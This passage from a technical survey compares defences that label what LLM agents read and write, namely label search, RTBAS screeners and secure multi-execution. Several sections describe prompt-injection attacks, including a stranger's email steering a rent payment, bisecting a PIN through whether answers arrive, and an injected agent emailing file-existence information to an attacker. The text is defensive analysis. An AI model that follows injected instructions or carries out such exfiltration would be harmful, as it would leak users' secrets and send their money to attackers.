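| 7B, perplexity search | 17 (85%) | 1 of 18 |
| 7B, introspection | 9 (45%) | none |
| 70B, perplexity search | 19 (95%) | 2 of 21 |
| 70B, introspection | 16 (80%) | 2 of 18 |

When the search scored the correct answers instead, it improved all 20 labels and made no wrong upgrades with either model. The errors therefore arose when the model had failed to answer the question from the full context, so that the search was looking for the sources of a bad answer. The improvement in "more than 85% of the cases" reported in the paper's abstract refers to these 20 conversations. With so few, a score of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%. Introspection also came much closer here than on the synthetic data, because the model had to judge two documents instead of choosing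 among thousands of combinations.

### Tolerance and answer quality

The choice of λ strongly affected these results. If λ was too low, the search rejected sufficient contexts, and if it was too high, the search accepted contexts that lacked information the answer needed. The best value was similar for both model sizes but much higher for the news articles than for the synthetic data, which Siddiqui and colleagues attribute to the harder answers. They tuned λ on the same datasets, so the reported scores are probably close to the method's best on them.

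Part of this sensitivity comes from subtracting perplexities. A rise from 1.05 to 1.25 means the geometric mean of the token probabilities fell by 16%, whereas a rise from 3.00 to 3.20 means it fell by only about 6%. The same λ is stricter when the model was already unsure, so a developer can't simply reuse a value from short factual answers for long summaries. A limit on the ratio of the two perplexities would not have this problem.

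To check whether regeneration harmed the answers, Siddiqui and colleagues compared the old and new answers with the correct ones using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. The results were as expected. In the agent conversations where the low-integrity document was redundant and the label could therefore improve, the new answers scored slightly higher than the old ones, by 0.005 for the 7B model and 0.025 for the 70B model. Where the document was necessary, leaving it out lowered the score by 0.34 for the 7B model and 0.31 for the 70B model.

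The paper also reports that the 7B model's average score rose from 0.77 with the full context to 0.85 after regeneration, and suggests that dropping documents can sometimes improve an answer. The two averages can't cover the same conversations, because a gain of 0.005 in one half and a loss of 0.34 in the other would lower the average. ROUGE-L has the same weakness as perplexity, since a 100-word message with one wrong account number would still score about 0.99.

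### When a trusted source repeats an untrusted one

The search can make a label more permissive when new evidence arrives. In the paper's example, an untrusted source suggests a potentially dangerous command, and the model's answer repeating it is labeled untrusted. Later, a university's IT administrator confirms the command in a trusted message. The model would now be likely to give the same answer with only the trusted message as context, so the answer is labeled trusted. Siddiqui and colleagues describe this as a way for a trusted source to endorse information by quoting or repeating it.

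Endorsement is usually a deliberate decision, but here the administrator may not know that a label depends on the message. The search also measures only how likely the answer is, so a trusted message that quotes the command as a warning could make the answer likely enough to pass. Regeneration gives some protection because the model writes a new answer from the warning. If the system only relabelled the original answer, its advice to run the command would become trusted.

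The search also relies on correct initial labels. If a colleague's trusted email includes a forwarded message from a stranger, the search treats the stranger's text as trusted too, unless the forwarded part has its own label.

### Later work on newer models

Costa and colleagues, whose paper on FIDES shares six authors with this one, write that their framework could accommodate the method but that they leave it out for simplicity. Xu and colleagues ran the closest test on newer models. They used a simpler form of removal than Algorithm 1, taking one input at a time out of calls to four models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E2B, and recording how much the log-probability of the output fell.

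With the threshold set to miss about 1% of the inputs that did affect the output, removal correctly ruled out only 13–19% of the inputs that did not. Some outputs stay likely even after the program removes an input that the model used. Catching these cases requires a very low threshold, which most unused inputs also exceed. With an agent based on Qwen3-8B and a threshold that allowed a miss rate of about 5%, removal eliminated at most 15.7% of the unnecessary labels.

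These figures look much worse than the 57% that Siddiqui and colleagues reported for news articles, but that result came with about 23% wrong upgrades. Regeneration makes such a rate easier to tolerate, because a wrong upgrade then mainly lowers answer quality. A system that only relabels would need a setting closer to the stricter one, and would keep most of its unnecessary labels.

Xu and colleagues also tested duplicated text, where removing one input at a time works poorly. When the prompt contained two more copies of a used input, the chance that it scored higher than an unused one fell from 93–97% to 54–69%, where guessing gives 50%. Algorithm 1 avoids this problem because it removes all restricted copies together.

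*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes removing or altering inputs and measuring how the distribution of the agent's actions changes. For a payment, the test could compare how often the agent pays each account with and without the email, so the length of the surrounding message would not matter. The paper also suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each labelled input. Each sink would then need a rule for how much untrusted or private information it accepts.

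## How can a judge model or an attention screener decide what the agent may see?

Zhong and colleagues built RTBAS (Robust Tool-Based Agent System), which estimates once per message which regions of the context matter, whereas label search tests one smaller context after another. Before the agent writes each message, a dependency screener reads the whole context and picks the regions the message depends on. RTBAS hides everything more restricted than those regions, and the agent writes its message from what is left. One version of the screener is a language model that acts as a judge, and the other is a small classifier that uses attention scores.

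### One step of the agent

A developer who uses RTBAS supplies a lattice of labels, the labels of the regions in each tool's results, and a policy that states the most restrictive label each tool accepts. In an email, for instance, the subject and body might be untrusted because a stranger can write anything there, while the sender field might be trusted because it has to follow a strict format. Each step then runs as follows:

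1. The screener reads the full history and picks the relevant regions.
2. The program computes the join of their labels, L.
3. The program masks every region whose label may not flow to L, replacing it with a placeholder.
4. The agent's model reads the masked history and writes its tool calls.
5. The program compares L with the policy of each tool called. If the tool accepts L, the call runs. Otherwise the program asks the user, and skips the call if the user refuses.
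6. The tool's result enters the history with the join of L and the tool's own label for it.

Before the model answers the user, the program repeats the first three steps, and the answer gets the new L as its label.

Zhong and colleagues write that masking hides everything "more restrictive" than L, but their algorithm is stricter and keeps a region only if its label is L or more permissive. The two rules differ when neither L nor the region's label is more restrictive than the other. For example, if L is (trusted, private), the label of a public but untrusted email isn't more restrictive than L, so the written description would leave the email visible. The algorithm hides it, as the scheme's security requires.

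The masking depends only on labels, so it doesn't hide everything the screener considers irrelevant. Suppose the user asks the agent to answer a stranger's email. Because that email is relevant, L becomes untrusted, and every other untrusted public region in the context stays visible, including any that contains an injection. The program would still stop a payment at this step, because L is untrusted. But if a tool accepts untrusted data, the program would run the call without asking, even if an injection prompted it.

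L also applies to the whole step, so if the model requests two calls at once, both get the same label, even if only one uses the private data that made L private. The results inherit L as well, so a weather forecast requested in the same step as a bank transfer would enter the history as private. Label creep still occurs, but more slowly than under conservative propagation.

The paper's pseudocode has an error in the step where the model answers the user. It masks the history but then passes the unmasked version to the model. This is probably a slip, since the paper elsewhere defines the answering function as taking the masked history. But a developer who copied the line as printed would create a security hole. The answer could draw on an untrusted email while carrying a trusted label, and later steps would treat it as trusted.

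RTBAS treats any region without a label as public and trusted. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest the opposite default, giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label. Forgetting to label a tool's output causes false alarms under their default, but in RTBAS it lets untrusted text pass as trusted.

The tools must also handle the labels correctly. In Zhong and colleagues' example, one tool is allowed to send private messages and another returns sent messages as public data. An agent that sends a private note to the user and then reads the sent folder gets the note back with a public label. No screener can catch this, because the label is already wrong when the text enters the context.

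### Four ways to screen the rent payment

In the rent example, the context holds the request (trusted, public), the contact entry (trusted, private) and the stranger's email (untrusted, public), and the payment tool accepts any label up to (trusted, private). What happens next depends on which regions the screener picks:

| Regions picked | L | Regions the model sees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and contact entry | (trusted, private) | Request and contact entry | The payment runs |
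| All three | (untrusted, private) | All three | The program asks the user |
| Request only | (trusted, public) | Request only | The model has no account number |
| Request and email | (untrusted, public) | Request and email | The program asks the user about any payment |

The first row shows a result that conservative propagation could not give. The email advertises garden furniture, the screener leaves it out, and the agent pays the rent without asking the user to confirm. If the screener also leaves out an email announcing a new bank account, the model pays the old account without seeing the change.

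If the screener picks the email as well, the program masks nothing and the model may write a payment to the attacker's account. The policy check catches the payment, but the user then has to decide whether to approve it and must notice that the account number is wrong. If the screener kept picking the furniture advertisement, users would get too many approval requests to read them carefully.

In the third row, the screener misses the contact entry. The agent can look up the contact again, but the screener will also decide whether the agent sees the new result. Zhong and colleagues argue that such mistakes can hurt performance but not security, because the masking always matches the label.

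Suppose that, in the rent payment example, an untrusted web page repeats the account number that the trusted contact entry already gives. Label search would drop the untrusted label because the trusted text is sufficient. A screener asked which regions are relevant could reasonably pick both, and the payment would then need the user's approval. Relevance is a looser test than sufficiency, so even a screener that answers correctly can leave a label more restrictive than necessary.

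### The judge

The judge is a language model, GPT-4o in the tests, that reads the same context as the agent. The program wraps each region in numbered markers so the judge can refer to regions by number instead of quoting them. It puts the judge's instructions at both the start and end of the context, a technique called prompt sandwiching, because a model can lose track of instructions that precede a long text. It also forces the judge to reply through a tool call with a fixed format, which ensures a usable list of regions.

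The judge runs before the agent writes its next message, so it has to predict what that message will need. In the rent example, it must infer that the agent is about to make a payment and that a payment needs the contact entry. If the agent instead checks the calendar for the due date first, the judge may have picked the wrong regions. Removal-based estimators don't have this problem because they work from an existing output.

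One advantage of prediction is that the judge can reason about the task in words before it answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that this helps it with unfamiliar tasks and indirect dependencies. The judge also needs no access to any model's internals, so a developer can use it with a commercial model that returns only text.

### The attention screener

The other screener does start from an output, a preliminary message that the agent's model writes from the full context. A small open model, Phi-3-Mini-128K, then processes the context and this message, and the program records the attention from the message's tokens to each earlier token. It weights these scores by their gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in a score would affect the model's prediction. After the screener picks its regions, the program discards the preliminary message, masks the context and has the agent's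 model write the message again.

The program has to reduce thousands of token scores to a few numbers for each region. If Aᵢ is the score of token i, the first two features of a region are

share = (sum of Aᵢ in the region) / (sum of Aᵢ in the whole input)

density = share × (tokens in the input) / (tokens in the region).

Suppose the input has 2,000 tokens. The contact entry has 50 of them and receives 10% of the attention, while the furniture email has 1,000 and receives 20%. The email looks twice as important by share, but the contact entry has a density score of 4, or four times the average attention per token, compared with 0.4 for the email. The remaining features are the 20th, 50th, 80th and 99th percentiles of the scores within the region. The 99th percentile can pick up a single important passage in a long email that an average would hide.

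A small neural network, a two-layer LSTM (long short-term memory), then makes a yes-or-no decision about each region. It reads the regions in order and carries a summary forward, so each decision can take into account earlier regions but not later ones. Zhong and colleagues trained the network on data from 40 labelled test cases in AgentDojo. It was right 85% of the time on the training data and 81% on test data.

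An accuracy of 81% is modest for this purpose. If the errors were independent, the network would classify all the regions in a ten-region context correctly only about 12% of the time. Many errors would do no harm, because L stays the same if another relevant region has the same label. But the accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish between picking an irrelevant region, which leads to a needless question for the user, and missing a relevant one, which can leave the agent without information it needs.

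Another problem is that the attention scores don't come from GPT-4o, which writes the messages. Its internals are not public, so the program instead measures how Phi-3-Mini attends to GPT-4o's text. The two models may rely on different parts of the context. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attention approach for newer models in *GIF* and found that raw attention was a weak guide to influence.

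### Injection attacks on AgentDojo

Zhong and colleagues tested both screeners on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. They paired each user task with every injection in its setting, which gave 629 attack cases: 144 in banking, 140 in travel, 105 in Slack and 240 in office work. They assigned labels by general rules instead of tailoring them to each task. They marked text from outside sources, such as hotel reviews, web pages and the notes on incoming transfers, as untrusted. Tools with serious side effects, such as sending money or booking a hotel, required trusted data.

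No user took part in the test, so the program skipped every call for which RTBAS would have asked for confirmation. The utility figures, which measure the share of user tasks the agent completed, therefore correspond to a user who refuses every request. The agent would complete more tasks with a real user, who would approve some requests.

RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy. This result follows from the labels and the policy check, and conservative propagation would have achieved it too. The screeners' contribution has to show up in utility. Under attack, the agent lost less than 1% of its utility with the judge and 3% with the attention screener, compared with an agent that had no defence. (The paper's abstract gives a single figure of 2%.)

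Without attacks, the losses were larger, at 10% for the judge and 7.4% for the attention screener. This is presumably in part because injections also distract an undefended agent from its task, which lowers the baseline under attack. The figures without attacks better reflect everyday use, since most of the text an agent reads is harmless. The gap between the two screeners is only two or three of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, too few to rank them. The attention screener was also trained on AgentDojo cases, which may have helped it.

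AgentDojo's tool filter is a simpler defence that did better on harmless input. A model decides at the start which tools the user's request calls for, and the filter removes the others. This slightly raised utility when there was no attack, perhaps, as Zhong and colleagues speculate, because choosing the tools serves as a rough plan. But the filter can't stop an attack that uses the same tool as the user's request. For example, if an agent needs a payment tool to pay the user's rent, an attacker can get it to send money to a stranger with the same tool.

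Results varied widely between the four settings. In travel and office work, RTBAS completed more tasks than any other method, and on average 5% more than the undefended agent. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the finer labels and more precise policies that these settings allow. Masking may also have removed irrelevant text that would have distracted the model.

In Slack, utility fell to 33% with the attention screener and 22% with the judge, less than half of the average across settings. Many Slack tasks ask the agent to read a web page and act on what it finds, or to post a summary of the page in a channel. The output really depends on untrusted text, as it does in the banking tasks that require following a file's instructions, so a better screener would not raise the score much. Zhong and colleagues consider these tasks unsafe without confirmation, because an injection copied into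 a trusted channel could spread to other agents. The remedy would be to have a user check the summary, or to adopt a policy that lets the channel accept untrusted text and labels it accordingly.

### Private data in 37 tasks

To test for leaks, Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks by hand: 12 with the payment app Venmo, 12 about booking flights and 13 about shopping on Amazon. Each task begins mid-conversation, with a context that may already contain private data such as a card number, a passport number or past orders. The user then asks for something that may or may not require that data. Booking a flight requires a card number, for example, but recommending products doesn't.

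An ideal system asks the user before private data leaves and stays silent otherwise. The paper reports how often each method failed in either direction:

| Method | Needless requests | Missing requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mask all private data and never ask | 0 of 37 | 19 of 37 |
| Always ask, as OpenAI's GPTs did | 11 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| RTBAS with the judge | 3 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
| RTBAS with the attention screener | 6 of 37 | 4 of 37 |

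The paper calls these the false positive rate and the false negative rate, but its definitions appear to be swapped. It defines a false positive as a leak that the system fails to detect. By that definition, always asking would have missed leaks in 30% of the tasks, which makes no sense for a method that asks every time. The paper's discussion of the results uses the terms in the usual way, as does the table above.

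A missing request doesn't leak the private data, because the program has masked it. The agent carries on without the data and usually fails the task. For example, an agent that can't see the card number doesn't book the flight, and the user is never asked to approve the number's use.

The published rates also look low because they divide by all 37 tasks. The method that never asks missed 19 requests, so presumably 19 tasks needed one. Each screener missed four of those 19, or 21%, while the paper reports 11%. Dividing the needless requests by the other 18 tasks would roughly double those rates too. The screeners still did much better than either extreme, but with so few tasks, the difference between three needless requests and six could easily be due to chance.

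Zhong and colleagues also found that if the user refused every request, the agent completed 40% of tasks with the judge and 43% with the attention screener, compared with 35% when everything was masked and none when it always asked. RTBAS lost one task in 15 compared with a human expert who decided when to ask, because the screener had attached the user's booking history to an ordinary flight search. If the user approved every request, the agent completed 83% of the Venmo tasks with the judge, 75% with the screener, and 83% when it always asked. RTBAS therefore loses few tasks when the user is willing to approve calls, and it asks less often.

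A stricter test checked whether each tool call had exactly the right label. The labels recorded which categories of private data the call involved, because a user willing to give an airline a card number might refuse to give it a social security number. The method that masks everything got 22.3% of the labels right, and the one that assumes every call leaks every secret got 56.7%. According to the paper's text, RTBAS got about 70% with the judge and 57% with the attention screener, although the table lists both results (70.0% and 57.3%) under the same column name, RTBAS with the judge.

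If that reading is correct, the attention screener was hardly better at identifying categories than a rule that ignores the context's influence. The screener had done as well as the judge on AgentDojo, where it was trained and the labels were simpler. Zhong and colleagues conclude that it finds the dependencies a task requires but may miss subtler ones. This weakness matters less for a system that only decides whether to ask the user than for one that must tell the user what information is about to leave.

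### The cost compared with label search

Both screeners roughly doubled the cost of running the agent. Zhong and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo's banking tasks, averaged per task:

| Method | Price | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | $0.015 | 4.4 s | 2,710 |
| Tool filter | $0.009 | 4.9 s | 1,505 |
| RTBAS with the attention screener | $0.028 | 8.7 s | 5,049 |
| RTBAS with the judge | $0.032 | 9.7 s | 5,852 |

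The judge reads the entire history before every message, so the agent's context goes through a large model twice. The attention screener needs no judge, and the paper describes its small model and LSTM as adding minimal overhead. But the agent's model still writes each message twice, which accounts for most of the extra cost. Zhong and colleagues suggest having a smaller model write the preliminary message, since the program discards it. A smaller judge would also save money, but in their early experiments small local models did poorly as general-purpose judges without further training.

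Zhong and colleagues reject the label search of Siddiqui and colleagues as too costly. Siddiqui and colleagues list the additional model calls as a limitation of their method too, but the number of calls can't exceed the number of labels. Their paper cites RTBAS without replying to the criticism, so the comparison has to come from how the methods work. For a single message, they need:

| Method | Messages the agent's model writes | Other work, two labels | Other work, four labels | Other work, 16,384 labels |
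|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label search | 2 | 1 scoring pass | Up to 3 scoring passes | Up to 16,383 scoring passes |
| Judge | 1 | 1 judge run | 1 judge run | 1 judge run |
| Attention screener | 2 | 1 pass through a small model | 1 pass through a small model | 1 pass through a small model |

The criticism does not hold when the only labels are trusted and untrusted. Label search then takes about as long as the attention screener, because a scoring pass is much quicker than writing a new message. With the four labels in the rent payment, label search needs at most two more passes.

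The criticism is fair when the labels are numerous and have no single order. The flight-booking tasks, for example, involve four categories of private data: card numbers, passport numbers, addresses and booked itineraries. If each category has its own label, there are 16 combinations, and label search may have to test 15 of them before a single tool call. The computation a screener needs doesn't depend on the number of labels, because the screener decides about regions and the program computes the join afterwards.

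Label search works on a finished message, so a program could first check whether the conservative label already satisfies the tool's policy, and search only if it doesn't. The judge has to run before the program knows which tool the agent will call. If most calls in a session go to tools that accept any label, such as reading a calendar, label search could take less compute than the judge, even with several labels. But the program would have to keep the conservative label on every result it had not examined.

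The accuracy of the two methods is harder to compare because neither team ran the other's method on its own tasks. The nearest substitute for the RTBAS judge is the introspection baseline of Siddiqui and colleagues, which fell furthest behind label search when there were many labels. The judge's efficiency advantage is also greatest when there are many labels. However, GPT-4o might have narrowed the accuracy gap, since it is a much stronger model than Llama-2.

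## Does rerunning the model on a reduced context make the label safe?

Label search and RTBAS choose labels differently, but in both, the program removes everything the chosen label rules out before the model writes the returned text. A mistaken or manipulated estimate therefore cannot make the label unsafe for the content of that text, as Siddiqui and colleagues conclude for label search and Zhong and colleagues claim for RTBAS's screeners. But the program chooses the label after reading everything, and that choice can reveal private information or give an attacker some control over what the agent does.

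### What the guarantee covers

The argument has four premises:

1. Every region in the context has a correct label.
2. When the model writes the returned text, it reads only regions whose labels are L′ or more permissive, where L′ is the chosen label.
3. No other information passes from the excluded regions to that run.
4. The program returns only the text from that run and discards any earlier draft.

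So for a given L′, replacing an excluded region with any other text cannot change the returned text or, if the model picks tokens at random, the probabilities of the possible texts. This holds for every email the stranger might have sent, whereas a removal test only compares the actual email with no email. It also doesn't depend on trusting the model, because ordinary code removes the excluded regions.

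None of the premises requires the influence estimate to be accurate, so a mistaken estimate can lead to a worse answer or a needless confirmation request but cannot break the guarantee. Relabelling the answer without regenerating it does not satisfy the second and fourth premises, so the guarantee does not cover it. In the news test of Siddiqui and colleagues, relabelling alone would have marked every wrongly upgraded answer as high-integrity even though the answer relied on a low-integrity article. With regeneration, the model has to answer from the high-integrity article alone, so the answer may be wrong but contains nothing from the low-integrity one.

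An implementation can still break the premises in easily overlooked ways. Suppose a search tool returns the five best matches from public and private files together, and one of the five is private. Deleting it leaves four public files, whereas a search of only the public files would have returned a fifth. The public answer therefore depends on whether a private file matched the search. An attacker could similarly publish pages that push a trusted page out of the results. The wrapper of Siddiqui and colleagues has this gap because it reuses the results of the first search. Searching again among only the permitted documents would close it.

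RTBAS has a smaller gap of the same kind. It replaces each masked message with a placeholder, so the model can still see how many messages were hidden and where they were. Deleting the messages instead would avoid this.

A region's label also has to reflect why the region is in the context. If a private note leads an agent to look up a clinic's public web page, the fact that the agent looked it up is private even though the page is public. RTBAS therefore combines the tool result's label with the label of the step that made the call.

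### Secure multi-execution

The idea of protecting an output by withholding inputs is older than language models. *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) proposed running a program once for each security level. Each run receives the real inputs at its own level and below, and default values in place of the rest. Each output channel also has a level, and only the run at that level may write to it.

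Their example is a malicious script on a webmail page. The script reads the email a user is writing and adds the text to the address of a banner image, so that loading the image sends the email to the image's host. With two levels, the system runs the script twice. The public run gets "undefined" instead of the email and loads the banner without revealing anything. The private run reads the real email, but the system ignores its request for the image because only the public run may request it.

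Devriese and Piessens prove two results for a simple deterministic language. First, every program satisfies noninterference under this scheme, and if the lower-level runs go first, even the timing of public outputs doesn't leak secrets. Second, if a program already satisfied noninterference and would have finished normally, the scheme doesn't change its inputs and outputs. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld call this second property transparency in *Secure Multi-Execution*.

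A language model gets the first benefit but rarely the second, because its answer usually depends at least slightly on everything it reads. The public run may therefore produce a different answer than a run with the full context would have.

Siddiqui and colleagues relate their method to secure multi-execution, since both run a program on inputs restricted by level. But Devriese and Piessens fix the level of each output channel in advance, so a public channel always gets the output of the public run. Label search first reads all the inputs and then decides whether a public answer is good enough, and the proof for secure multi-execution does not cover that decision.

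### How the choice of label reveals a secret

Suppose a company's assistant answers emails from customers. Its program sends an answer automatically if the answer is labeled public, and otherwise holds it for an employee to check. A customer asks whether a supplier, Orchard, is an independent company. The context contains a public web page saying that it is, and a private memo about the company's plans.

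| The private memo | Answer from the full context | Label | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks with Orchard | Orchard is independent | Public, because the web page is enough | The answer |
| The company will buy Orchard on Monday | Orchard will soon have a new owner | Private | Nothing until an employee checks |

When the customer gets an immediate answer, its text comes entirely from the public page, as guaranteed. But a customer who knows how the system works can tell from a delay that the memo matters. The estimator is correct in both cases, and a more accurate estimator would make the timing a more reliable signal.

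RTBAS can leak in the same way. Its screener reads the memo to decide whether it is relevant, and that decision determines whether the program sends the email or asks the user first.

Siddiqui and colleagues define an illicit flow as confidential data affecting an output labelled public, so the leak counts as a violation. For this customer, regeneration provides a weaker property, termination-insensitive noninterference, which lets private data affect whether a program finishes but nothing else about its public output. If holding back the answer counts as not finishing, the memo affects only whether the customer gets the answer.

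The weaker property can fail if the recipient is allowed to see answers with several different labels. Suppose an employee is allowed to read public and finance documents, but not legal ones. A legal memo could determine whether the program removes the finance documents before the model writes the answer. The employee gets an answer either way, but its content depends on the memo.

### How much one answer can reveal

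An outsider who can distinguish n outcomes of a query learns at most log₂ n bits from seeing which one occurred. An outsider who sees only whether the query was answered can distinguish two outcomes, and so learns at most one bit. One who could see which of four labels the program chose would learn up to two bits, and one who could distinguish all 16,384 label combinations of 14 separately labelled documents would learn up to 14 bits.

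The outcomes include anything the observer can notice, such as a delay. Label search makes more scoring passes for some contexts than for others, so the observer could learn something about the context from response times even when the final label is the same.

The limit over k queries is k × log₂ n bits. Suppose the company's assistant can also read a file containing a four-digit PIN, and an attacker asks it to explain what the file says about PINs if the PIN is 5000 or higher, and otherwise to give the shop's opening hours. If the model complies, the label depends on the PIN, and the attacker can tell which half of the range contains the PIN by whether an answer arrives. There are 10,000 possible PINs, so 14 such requests are enough to find the right one, even if every answer the attacker gets comes only from public text.

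The attacker needs to choose the questions for this to work. Repeating the Orchard question would mostly produce the same bit again.

A leak of only a few bits can still do a lot of harm. If one memo in 100 concerns a takeover, the presence or absence of an answer reveals only about 0.08 bits on average, but the customer whose answer is late learns about the takeover.

### What an attacker can do to a trusted answer

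For integrity, an attacker who can write untrusted text may influence which label the program chooses. In the rent example, a stranger's email could appear relevant enough that the program holds the payment for confirmation. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can make the agent less useful by adding distracting text that prevents their search from improving a label.

The attacker cannot put an account number into a payment labelled trusted, because the model never sees the email when it writes that payment. But if the program can choose between several trusted contexts, the attacker may be able to influence which one it uses. Suppose the landlord's website, which the developer labelled (trusted, public), still shows an old account number, while the user's private contact entry has the new one. If the attacker's email makes RTBAS's screener pick the website and omit the contact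 entry, the chosen label is (trusted, public). The program then masks both the email and the contact entry, and the agent pays the old account. The payment passes the check even though the attacker chose which account received the money.

The log₂ n limit applies here too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) applies it to an agent that reads an untrusted email, assigns it one of n fixed categories and puts the category in the subject line of a reply. The program deliberately treats the category as trusted. An attacker can change which category the agent picks, which gives at most log₂ n bits of control, but cannot put their own text in the subject line. That control may be harmless when the options are two email categories, but not when they are two bank accounts.

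A developer can accidentally give the attacker more control by having a program rerun the model on the reduced context until the new answer resembles the original one. The original answer may contain the attacker's text, so the attacker can influence which new answer the program accepts. With 16 different answers to choose from, the attacker gets up to four bits of control, even though the model wrote each answer from trusted text alone.

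### Older leaks through labels that change

Security researchers found the same problem in ordinary programs where a variable's label can change while the program runs. Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2015), in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, explain it with an example equivalent to this one, in which only *secret* starts with a private label:

```
copy = true
flag = false
if secret: flag = true
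if not flag: copy = false
```

If *secret* is true, the third line changes *flag* to true and makes its label private. The last line then does nothing, so *copy* stays true and public. If *secret* is false, the third line does nothing and *flag* stays public. The last line then sets *copy* to false but leaves it public, because the line's condition used only public data. Either way, *copy* ends up with the value of *secret* and a public label.

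The leak occurs because the label of *flag* depends on *secret*, just as the label of the Orchard answer depends on the memo. In systems that also let a program read labels directly, the attacker can check whether *flag* has become private.

One standard defence, called no-sensitive-upgrade, stops a program when a private condition would cause it to raise the label of a public variable. Here it would stop the program at the third line if *secret* were true. *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* explains that this also stops harmless programs, such as one that never uses the variable again. A more lenient rule, permissive-upgrade, marks the variable as partially leaked and stops the program only if it later makes a decision based on it. Under both rules, an observer can still learn one bit from whether the program stopped.

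Garby and colleagues found both kinds of leak in CaMeL, an agent system in which a model writes a program to carry out the user's request and an interpreter tracks labels as the program runs. The interpreter raised a variable's label only if the program ran the assignment, so a version of the code above could leak whether an account balance exceeded a threshold. CaMeL also retried failed programs in a loop that did not track labels, so an attacker could learn one bit of a secret from whether the security policy had blocked an attempt. Garby and colleagues explain how an attacker could repeat this to leak the whole secret.

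Their own language treats the conversation with the model as a labelled variable. If a private condition determines whether a program adds a message to a public conversation, the program stops. A comparable rule for influence-based labelling would forbid choosing a public label after reading private text. That would stop the leak, but it would also rule out label search and RTBAS's screeners as published.

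### When the agent learns that a call was blocked

The bit can also leak through the agent itself. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that follows an injected instruction to read a protected password file. The program denies access, but the error message is "permission denied" instead of "file not found", so the agent learns that the file exists and emails this fact to the attacker. No data from the file entered the context, so a system that tracks only the labels of returned data allows the email. An attacker can probe many files this way and send out the combined results. The attacker can also disguise the information, for example by having a calculator tool encode it as a number.

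An agent that estimates influence can create the same signal. If the program tells the agent that it blocked a message because a private memo influenced it, the agent learns that the memo mattered, so the notice needs a private label. RTBAS treats unlabelled regions as trusted and public, so a developer who adds such notices without labelling them would reopen the leak. The published algorithm adds nothing to the history when the user refuses a call, but the model might still infer the refusal from the missing result.

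Chinaei addresses this by recording each refusal and treating the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. The paper's system, the Agentic Reference Monitor, checks a graph of these links before it allows a call. It blocked all three attack scenarios in the paper, while a simpler tracker missed them all, and each check took less than a millisecond. Three scenarios are too few to estimate how often the method works. The method also flags harmless calls that follow a refusal. Chinaei presents this as a deliberate trade-off, since nobody can see whether the refusal affected the model's decision.

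### What it costs to close the leak

The most reliable remedy is to set the label before the program reads anything restricted. If the assistant's emails must always be public, the program can retrieve only public documents, as Siddiqui and colleagues suggest for cases where the required label is known. The assistant then tells the customer that Orchard is independent whatever the memo contains, so the customer learns nothing about the takeover, but the answer could be misleading just before the deal. The program could run the model again with the memo and send that version to an employee, but an employee who then corrected the customer would be deliberately releasing information.

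If the application doesn't know the label in advance, it can run the model once for every possible label and send each output only to channels at that level. With two labels this takes two runs, no more than label search needs, and it avoids the scoring pass. But *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (2021) explains that secure multi-execution needs a run for each combination of the labels in the input, so 14 separately labelled documents need 16,384 runs.

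Tool calls make this harder for agents. A call that both acts on the world and returns a result should happen only once, even if several runs request it. Devriese and Piessens have the lowest permitted run make the call while the higher runs wait for its result. This works if all the runs make the same calls in the same order, which a language model cannot guarantee.

Another option is to let the selector, the part of the program that chooses the regions or the label, read only the labels and any text that is already permitted. For example, it could be told that a private memo exists, without being shown the text, and use the customer's question to decide whether the memo is likely to be relevant. The memo's content then can't affect the choice, though its existence still can. To protect both confidentiality and integrity, the selector may read only text that is both trusted and public. In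 the rent example, that leaves only the user's request, which is enough to infer that a payment needs a contact entry. But the selector could not recognise that an email about a changed meeting mattered to a request to book a train. Label search could not work this way, because it scores an answer that the model wrote from the full context.

A program can also treat the choice itself as tainted. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's plan step by step. It gives each step the combined restrictions of the data the step uses and the decisions that caused it to run. A program-counter label records the restrictions from those decisions. Zhong and colleagues compare RTBAS's chosen label to a program-counter label, but RTBAS's label leaves out the restrictions of text that the screener read and judged irrelevant. Adding the labels of everything the screener read would make the comparison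 exact, but it would also restore the conservative label and remove all the benefit of estimating influence.

Buiras and colleagues keep some of that benefit by giving each label a second label, which records how sensitive the choice of the first is. The Orchard answer would then have public content but a private choice of label. The program could show it to any employee who may read the memo, but could not let a customer learn anything from whether it arrived. A payment could likewise have trusted content but an untrusted choice of label, and a cautious policy might allow it only for small amounts. Developers would have to write a second rule for every sink and decide how much harm an attacker could do by choosing between permitted outcomes.

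An application can accept the leak and limit the number of queries. With two visible outcomes, a limit of five questions a day caps the leak at five bits a day, compared with the 13.3 bits in a random four-digit PIN. After the fifth question, the program would use the conservative label or a label fixed in advance. The limit would have to cover all of an attacker's accounts and last as long as the secret matters, because the PIN would otherwise be exposed on the third day. It would also restrict honest customers who ask many questions, and it would not have protected the Orchard takeover, because a single delayed answer was enough to reveal it.

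## Do attention and gradients reveal which inputs mattered?

A program with access to the model's internals can get evidence of influence with less computation than removing inputs would take, because the model already computes attention weights and one extra pass yields gradients. Raw attention weights are poor evidence that an input mattered, but corrected versions work much better. Gradients also do well in tests. Geometric Information Flow (GIF), a method by Štorek and colleagues, adds a mathematical guarantee to gradients, but only for very small changes to the input.

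### What an attention weight measures

A transformer represents each token as a vector of numbers and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has several attention heads, which let a token take in information from earlier ones. For token i, a head computes

zᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where the sum runs over every token j up to and including i. The value vector vⱼ is the information that token j offers, and the attention weights αᵢⱼ are positive and sum to 1. A weight is therefore one token's share of one average, in one head of one layer. Even a small model such as LLaMA-3.2-1B, with 16 layers of 32 heads, produces 512 weights for every pair of tokens.

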